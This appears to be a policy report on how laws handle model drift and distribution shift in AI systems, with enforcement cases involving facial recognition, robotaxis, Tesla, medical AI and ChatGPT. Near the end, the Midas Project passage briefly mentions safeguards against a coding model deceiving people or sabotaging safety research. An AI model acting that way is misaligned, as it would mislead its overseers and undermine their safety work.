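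In other fields, some outcomes never become known. A bank that rejects a loan application does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid. If its credit model starts rejecting applicants who would have repaid, the bank will not see the error in its records of approved loans. To detect it, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects and accept the losses.

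### Comparing inputs

Comparing this month's inputs with those in the test record needs no correct answers. Lenders have long used the population stability index for this. It sorts cases into categories and compares each category's share of the total before and after:

index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed, and every change adds a positive amount. Take the two hospitals, and assume that their scanner mixes of 90/10 and 30/70 hold for all patients:

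(0.30 − 0.90) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.90) + (0.70 − 0.10) × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.10) = 0.66 + 1.17 = 1.83

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 1.83 is enormous. An inspector could calculate it in an afternoon from the hospitals' appointment records. But it measures change, which is not the same as harm:

| What changes | Index | Detection rate |
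|---|---|---|
| Scanner mix, from 90/10 to 30/70 | 1.83 | Falls from 93% to 81% |
| Scanner mix, from 30/70 to 90/10 | 1.83 | Rises from 81% to 93% |
| Software on scanner A, with the same scanner mix | 0 | Falls from 92% to 85% on scanner A |
| Share of women recalled, from 4% to 12% | 0.09 | Unknown |

The first two rows have the same index because the formula gives the same result in both directions. A hospital that replaced its B machines with better ones would set off the same alarm as one that replaced better machines with B machines.

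In the third row the categories are scanner models, and no model's share has changed. Making each software version a separate category doesn't quite solve this, because a new version's old share is zero and the formula divides by that share. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but the index then depends on the number they pick. It is simpler to treat any version missing from the test record as a change in its own right, as the earlier definition of "change in inputs" does.

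The fourth row is the most worrying. Recalls triple, but the index still indicates little change because most women are in the "not recalled" category both before and after. The increase would easily exceed the earlier definition's three-point limit on the recall rate.

The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. With ten categories, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 when each sample has 100 scans, and about 0.002 when each has 10,000. And comparing inputs cannot detect concept drift.

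A high index should therefore trigger a closer look and never a fine by itself. Sometimes the closer look is only arithmetic. If the test record already has a detection rate for each scanner, the provider can work out the 81% without testing anything. The index is more useful for features that the record does not break down, such as the women's ages or the density of their breast tissue, which can hide tumours. An illustrative clause, with placeholder numbers:

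> Each month, the provider shall calculate the population stability index for age group and for breast density at each hospital, comparing the latest 5,000 examinations with the approved test record. If either index exceeds 0.25, or if the inputs change, the provider shall retest the system within 90 days. Until the system passes, a human reader shall also read every scan it clears at that hospital. If the system fails, the provider shall correct or withdraw it.

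The clause should also name the categories, since a provider that sorted women into just two, "under 70" and "70 or over", would rarely see a high index.

### Planned updates for medical devices

A provider that finds a problem has to be able to fix it. In the United States, retraining an approved device can require a new application to the FDA, which delays repairs. Since December 2022, a federal statute has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again each time. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

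Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For the scan reader, the first part might cover retraining the model on images from new scanner software. The second might allow a release only if the retrained model detects at least 90% of 200 confirmed cancers from that software version and recalls no more than 8% of women. The third would assess whether retraining for the new version makes the reader worse on the old one.

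This document is close to ideal for an inspector, who can compare a released version's test results with limits the manufacturer wrote down before it knew the results. The statute also lets the FDA require performance standards for the changes, and a notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Some changes still need a new application, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for identifying them. A manufacturer that misjudges whether a change needs one risks a warning letter.

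But a plan only permits a manufacturer to make changes. The statute does not require manufacturers to have a plan, or to retrain anything when a scanner changes, and a manufacturer that never hears about the upgrade can leave an excellent plan unused. A regulator could address this by approving a plan only if it also states what will trigger its use.

In a September 2025 request for public comments, which imposed no duties, the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response.

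### Monitoring, incidents and modifications in the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. They must also include a written monitoring plan in the technical documentation. As with Colorado's insurance rule, a missing plan is easier to prove than a bad one, because the monitoring only has to be "proportionate" and the article sets no metric, interval or threshold.

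A template could have supplied some of this. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, with a list of elements that every plan must contain. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, according to a summary by the Council of the European Union, and the July 2026 amendment removed it. According to Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation, the change gives providers flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. Losing the binding template weakens enforcement, because even a short list of required elements (metric, baseline, interval, threshold, response) would have given inspectors something to check.

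Whether Article 72 already applies is unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats it as in force since 2 August 2026 for products such as medical devices, because the amendment postponed only three sections of Chapter III. But one of those sections contains Article 6, which sets out which systems are high-risk. The scan reader's provider could also rely on Article 111's exemption for older systems, so a regulator that tried to fine the company today for lacking an Article 72 plan would probably lose.

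The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

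The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is valuable for machine learning because a provider that retrained its model and kept no copy of the old one could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

Incident reports work better for sudden failures than for drift, because it is hard to attribute any single missed tumour to the upgrade. The European Commission's guidance on what to report was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that November.

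For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves other harm to the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Article 88 of that regulation suits drift rather well. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of certain less serious incidents and expected side effects if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. They must also state in advance how they will identify such a rise and over what period. A drafter could apply the same idea to missed tumours by requiring a report when the rate of misses rises, whatever caused any single miss.

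Paragraph 4 of the Act's *Article 43* (European Commission) requires a system to go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". The 2026 amendment did not change this rule. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. *Recital 128* (European Commission) is broader, because it includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

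Neither version covers the upgrade to scanner A, because it changed somebody else's machine. The scan reader can therefore stay in use at 85% without a new assessment, while retraining it to get back to 92% might require one, which gives the provider a reason not to retrain it.

Providers can avoid most of this problem by planning changes in advance. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The exception mentions only systems that "continue to learn", but the definition in Article 3 excludes planned changes in general, so it should also protect a provider that retrains in batches. Official guidelines on substantial modifications are in preparation, according to a document on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange information. The guidelines could settle whether batch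 retraining is covered, but they cannot make a scanner upgrade count as a change to the system that reads the scans. A new law could cover scanner upgrades by requiring a new assessment after a change in inputs as well as after a change to the system.

### Bank models

American bank regulators have published guidance on monitoring models since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that three of them jointly replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes both ways of detecting shift. "Outcomes analysis" compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. "Ongoing monitoring" checks whether the model still performs as expected after changes in, for example, clients, products or market conditions. If results stay outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank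 may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

This guidance describes good practice more helpfully than Article 72 does, but it deliberately has almost no legal force. It states that it "does not set forth enforceable standards" and that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The 2011 version was not binding law either, but it told banks to review every model at least once a year, while the new one lets each bank decide how often. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, adds that the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The regulators plan to request information about how banks use these technologies.

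Suppose a large bank's model predicts that 2% of its borrowers will default, and the bank sets its threshold for concern at 3%. Then 5% default for four quarters in a row, and the bank does nothing. An examiner cannot criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. A footnote preserves the power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk, so the examiner would have to prove one of these. The bank's own threshold would be good evidence, much as drift is under the insurance bulletin, but using it this way might discourage other banks from writing thresholds down.

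### When the hospital has the data and the provider has the model

Under the bank guidance, a bank should validate and monitor the models it buys, even if the seller keeps the code, the data and the method secret. The AI Act puts the main burden on the seller. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must use the provider's instructions to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the hospital has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must also stop using the system and tell the authorities.

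Neither arrangement would work well alone for the scan reader. The hospital knows when its scanner gets new software and which women turned out to have cancer, but it cannot retrain the model and it sees too few cases. At 10,000 examinations a year, it would need five years to accumulate 400 cancer cases. The provider can retrain the model, and if it has 40 such customers, their combined cases reach 400 in under seven weeks. But it learns about upgrades and diagnoses only if the hospitals report them. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide but does not require them to provide any.

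The duties should follow what each party knows and controls. An illustrative clause, with placeholder numbers:

> A hospital shall tell the provider within two days of any change to a scanner's software. Every three months the hospital shall send the provider and the regulator, for each scanner model and software version, the number of examinations, recalls and confirmed cancers, and the number of confirmed cancers that the system missed. The provider shall combine the figures from all hospitals, publish the resulting rates and carry out any new test this law requires.

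The hospital sends counts and keeps the images, which avoids most privacy problems, although a count of one or two at a small hospital might still identify a patient. The regulator receives the same figures because the provider benefits from good results and might leave out a hospital with poor ones. Where a national screening programme already collects everybody's diagnoses, it could combine the figures instead. The law should also override any contract that forbids a hospital from sharing its results.

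The scanner's manufacturer knows about an upgrade before anyone else, but none of the rules above requires it to warn the makers of software that reads the scanner's images. Requiring it to send them sample images a month before each release would cost little and would let them begin testing before the first patient is scanned with the upgrade.

Software that runs on the provider's computers is easier to monitor because the provider sees every input. A chatbot company can compare this month's questions with last month's without asking customers for data, if privacy law allows it. If a customer downloads the model and runs it privately, the provider sees none of the inputs, so the duty to monitor has to fall on the customer.

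Someone must also have the power to shut the system down. The hospital can switch the scan reader off fastest, and it should have to do so if the provider warns it of a danger. The provider may be able to disable the system remotely at every hospital at once, but if it did this overnight, thousands of scans could pile up with nobody to read them. A law that requires withdrawal should therefore require hospitals to have a plan for reading scans without the system.

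## Which rules have been enforced

Since 2023, American and Italian authorities have banned, suspended or forced changes to several machine-learning systems. They mostly relied on broad laws, some decades older than the technology, about unfair practices, false advertising and unsafe products.

### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the system compared customers' faces with tens of thousands of photographs, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. It produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Employees searched innocent people, ordered them to leave or called the police on them.

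The FTC sued under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Shoppers could hardly avoid a system that Rite Aid had not told them about. The FTC could argue that the company had been careless without needing an error rate. It alleged that Rite Aid had not asked either supplier whether anyone had tested the technology for accuracy, and had no working procedure for tracking false matches.

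Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and paid no fine. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) required it to delete the photographs and any models derived from them, and banned it from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. Before using any other biometric surveillance system, or facial recognition once the ban ends, Rite Aid must test it under conditions that "materially replicate" those of actual use, and must repeat the test at least once a year. It must measure how often the outputs are wrong and whether that rate differs significantly between groups of people. It must also review whether the training data are "materially similar" to the data the system will process, and whether particular models of camera could affect the errors.

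These terms deal with distribution shift without naming it, and they are more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act. "Materially replicate" can be a demanding standard, because the number of false flags depends on how many photographs the system searches. Suppose a system wrongly matches two people's faces once in a million comparisons. If testers use a collection of 100 photographs, it will wrongly flag about one customer in 10,000. With 20,000 photographs, it will wrongly flag about one in 50, or 20 people a day in a shop with 1,000 daily customers. A test with the right cameras and lighting would therefore still be misleading if the collection was too small.

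The order has two weaknesses as a model for legislation. It sets no maximum error rate, so 20 false alarms a day would not automatically breach it. It also requires testers to get consent from everyone whose face they use, and volunteers who know about the cameras may look at them more directly than real shoppers do. Nobody is likely to find out how well the terms work, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, well before the ban was due to end.

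### Accuracy claims

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, which makes facial-recognition software, of claiming without evidence that its product was among the most accurate on the market and had "zero gender or racial bias". The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Face Value AI and Facial Recognition Technology Claims Draw FTC Scrutiny* reports that the company had used about 100,000 faces and created variations of them, and that the software ranked outside the top 100 in NIST's tests.

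The FTC again relied on Section 5, this time on its ban on deception. According to the FTC, the final order bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. The company can still sell software that makes more errors on some groups than on others, as long as it does not claim otherwise.

Another FTC case is closer to distribution shift. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. Workado had said it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts, but the FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing. The FTC's evidence therefore centered on the difference between academic and everyday text,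 although its legal claim was about advertising. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

Texas brought a similar case over false output. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000.

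The state's attorney general considered this figure "likely inaccurate" and a possible violation of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the Act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the September 2024 settlement included no fine. The settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces denies any violation, according to Troutman Pepper (2024). The company told the HIPAA Journal that its published rate was accurate and that the state could end the five-year agreement after one year.

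Proving a rate that low takes a lot of work. If the rate counts summaries, checkers would have to read about 300,000 of them, and find no severe errors, to show with 95% confidence that it was below 1 in 100,000. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours of work. Disproving the claim could take far less. If it were true, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would have only about a 1% chance of containing even one severe error, so finding two or three would be strong evidence against it. A regulator with a small budget can therefore challenge an extravagant claim more easily than a modest one.

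Laws against deception require someone to have made a claim. If the scan reader's provider kept advertising 92% detection on scanner A after learning that the spring upgrade had reduced it to 85%, a regulator would have a good case. If the provider had never published a figure, the regulator would probably need the law on unfair practices. That law has an advantage over a patient's lawsuit because the FTC can rely on likely injury to patients as a group, without proving which tumours were missed because of the upgrade.

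### Cruise and its permits

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, as IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* describes. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Engineers whom Cruise hired later found that the robotaxi's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

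Three weeks after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions. The DMV found that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It also relied on two testing rules, one on conduct that creates an unreasonable risk to the public and one on practices that require immediate suspension.

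None of these provisions concerns the operational design domain. A rule about the domain would have been little help, because the crash happened on an ordinary city street of the kind Cruise had permission to use, and a list of roads, speeds and weather does not usually cover a pedestrian under the car. The DMV could act on a failure that nobody had listed because the ground "not safe for the public's operation" is open-ended.

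The misrepresentation finding concerned what Cruise had shown officials. The DMV said the company first played a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise had five days to challenge the suspension, the Times of San Diego reported. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a federal criminal case. All three payments were for incomplete or false reports about the crash, not the driving itself.

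### Tesla's recall and the glare investigation

American law requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The law does not list such defects, so faulty software can count as one. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains how the agency applied the law to Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed under a driver's supervision.

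The investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489, for example because Autopilot was not in use or the data were insufficient. Of the remaining 467:

- In 211, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard.
- In 145, it left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

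The best evidence was how long the hazard had been visible before each frontal crash, which the agency could measure in 109 cases. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them. A car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres in five seconds. The agency also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a capable system with weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

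Those weak checks were the defect. NHTSA only had to decide that Tesla had done too little to keep drivers ready for the system's failures, not how reliably a driver-assistance system should recognise a lorry. The slippery-road crashes also show that a written restriction may give a manufacturer little protection. Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in those conditions, but NHTSA treated drivers' misuse as foreseeable.

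Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023 to change their software. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492 of them, almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure prevented crashes. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA told Tesla that one of the new safeguards was off by default in cars already on the road, and that testers could switch it on or off while driving.

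The next investigation concerns something much closer to an out-of-distribution input. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), also a supervised system, relies only on cameras to view the road and includes software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal, in which this software may have failed to detect glare or airborne particles such as dust, or to warn the driver in time. The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and it now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

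Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which vehicles had it.

In July NHTSA demanded the kind of figures a robustness rule could have required before sale. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise and how long it takes to alert the driver after recognising a problem.

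The request defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain does not count if the wipers can clear it, while wildfire smoke counts even if it isn't listed. This definition is good for an investigation. It would be less useful on its own in a statute because it depends on each car's abilities, so an inspector would have to test the car before knowing whether a condition counted.

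Tesla had until 23 September 2026 to answer eight of the questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Web and news searches found no later recall or closing document, so the investigation may still be open.

On the day it sent the information request, NHTSA also closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). A law about safety defects therefore excludes malfunctions that do little harm, much as NAIC's definition of drift excludes harmless shifts. Such a law can also leave a recurring error uncorrected until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

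### Warning letters for medical devices

In a warning letter, the FDA tells a company that it appears to be breaking the law and usually gives it 15 working days to respond. The letter imposes no penalty, but a seizure or lawsuit can follow.

One example, the FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), followed an inspection in Denver. Exer Labs had listed its app as equipment for measuring exercise, which does not need FDA review before sale. But it marketed the app as an AI tool to "screen, diagnose, and treat" disorders of the muscles, bones and nerves, according to Hogan Lovells' *Complying with FDA GMP rules for AI-enabled diagnostic devices*. The inspector also found quality management failures, including in audits and staff training.

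SeniorLife received a similar letter in August 2025. According to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025), it had relied on the same exemption for an app it said could "pre-diagnose" conditions including Alzheimer's disease. In both cases the FDA could compare the company's marketing with the text of the exemption, without testing whether the app worked.

*FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that earlier FDA warning letters about AI focused on whether a product was a medical device. In a newer letter, the FDA criticises a drug manufacturer for using AI improperly in its own work. The FDA has also sent letters about devices already on the market. *FDA cites companies for CGMP, marketing authorization, and clinical trial violations* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes one to Beta Bionics, which makes software that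 calculates insulin doses. The FDA cited the company's manufacturing practices and its reporting of problems to the agency.

The letter to Beta Bionics is the closest parallel to the case of the scan reader after the spring upgrade. The FDA could accuse the reader's manufacturer of mishandling complaints or failing to report injuries more easily than it could prove a seven-point fall in detection. But the agency sends device makers few warning letters on any subject. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) counted 14 issued in the first three months of 2026 and published by mid-May.

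### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. One reason was that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, which made the personal data in them inaccurate. The authority also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on that data, and did not check users' ages.

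OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Before restoring access, it offered people erasure of inaccurate information about them, but said that correcting the information was technically impossible at the time. The authority accepted this for the moment, so the accuracy principle led to an erasure option without anyone defining an acceptable error rate.

The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 on grounds that included the legal basis for training, transparency, the lack of age checks and an unreported data breach. It did not list inaccurate answers among the grounds. OpenAI said it would appeal. The complaints from noyb about a wrong birthday and an invented murder remain allegations until an authority decides them.

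### What the cases rested on

| Case | Legal basis | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Unfair practices | False matches, no adequate testing | Five-year ban and testing duties |
| IntelliVision and Workado | Deception | Unsupported accuracy claims | Future claims need evidence |
| Pieces | Deception | Doubtful hallucination rate | Explanation or outside audit |
| Cruise | Safety and misrepresentation rules for driverless vehicles | Dangerous reaction after a crash | Suspended permits |
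| Tesla Autopilot | Safety defect | Weak checks on drivers' attention | Recall |
| Tesla FSD | Alleged safety defect | Missing or late warnings in poor visibility | Investigation, upgraded in March 2026 |
| Exer Labs and SeniorLife | Device authorisation and quality rules | Medical claims beyond an exemption | Warning letters |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection, including accuracy | False statements about people, among other things | Temporary block |

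None of these cases rested on a clause that names distribution shift, model drift, robustness or adversarial examples. The accuracy principle comes closest, but legislators wrote it for personal data in general. California's rules are specific to driverless vehicles, but the provisions the DMV used are about safety and honesty. The technical detail appears in what the authorities demanded afterwards, such as Rite Aid's testing duties and the questions about fog and smoke.

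There is a fair argument that general laws worked. Authorities used them against shop cameras, cars and chatbots without waiting for new statutes, and a company could not escape them through a gap in a technical definition. A legislature should therefore not repeal such laws when it adds more specific ones.

But they worked slowly. Rite Aid used its system for about eight years, and the FTC sued three years after it stopped. Rite Aid would have breached a duty to test before use on the system's first day, although few legislatures would have thought to impose one in 2012. The FTC and Texas cases also ended in settlements, so no court decided how much testing is enough. Other retailers can copy Rite Aid's testing programme, but the settlement doesn't establish what error rate would have been lawful.

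### The clauses that name the failure

American insurance regulators are piloting an evaluation tool that includes questions on model drift from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, told an NAIC meeting that officials first ask how a company uses AI, then ask for more detail based on the answers. According to InsuranceNewsNet, the states in the pilot use the tool in their existing reviews of insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and they keep the information confidential.

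An examiner might therefore find that a car insurer's model still assumes its customers drive to work every day, and persuade the insurer to correct its prices, without the public hearing about it. We could infer little from a lack of published fines about how often this happens.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The group argued that because OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

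The accusation concerns the duty to follow a published framework, not the duty to report critical safety incidents. A court would probably have to interpret one sentence that OpenAI wrote about itself, which is a weakness of letting companies write their own obligations. But the court could interpret that sentence without measuring the model's tendency to deceive.

China's authorities enforce their AI rules partly through campaigns. In June 2025 the country's internet regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products. Its targets included unregistered services, missing labels on AI content, poorly controlled training data and weak safety measures. The total does not show how many products fell into each group. The campaign began before the standard with the 90% pass mark took effect, so it is not evidence that anyone has enforced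 that pass mark.

Nobody can be fined yet for breaching Article 15 of the EU AI Act, because its first duties begin in December 2027. The maximum fine will be €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000.

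The Act sets a higher maximum fine for banned uses of AI, €35 million or 7% of turnover. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. Misleading an inspector about the scan reader's 85% figure therefore carries a lower maximum fine than selling a reader that breaches Article 15, although the misleading statement would usually be easier to prove.

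### Why so few cases are public

Many of the specific rules are too new to have produced cases. Even when an authority investigates, the evidence may remain secret. In 2025 Tesla answered NHTSA's questions about its robotaxis in Austin but asked the agency to keep the answers confidential, and no public version was available, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

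Companies themselves may also lack the data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all FSD crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. During the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when a device such as an airbag deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. A regulator relying on this data alone would have missed most minor collisions, which could be the first sign that a system was getting worse.

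Regulators need people who can interpret the data they obtain. Insurance officials and industry representatives expect the bulletin to require more staff and training, InsuranceNewsNet reports. An ordinary investigator can compare an advertisement with a test report, but deciding whether a model has drifted may take a statistician several months. An agency with many complaints and few statisticians will therefore probably start with the advertising cases.
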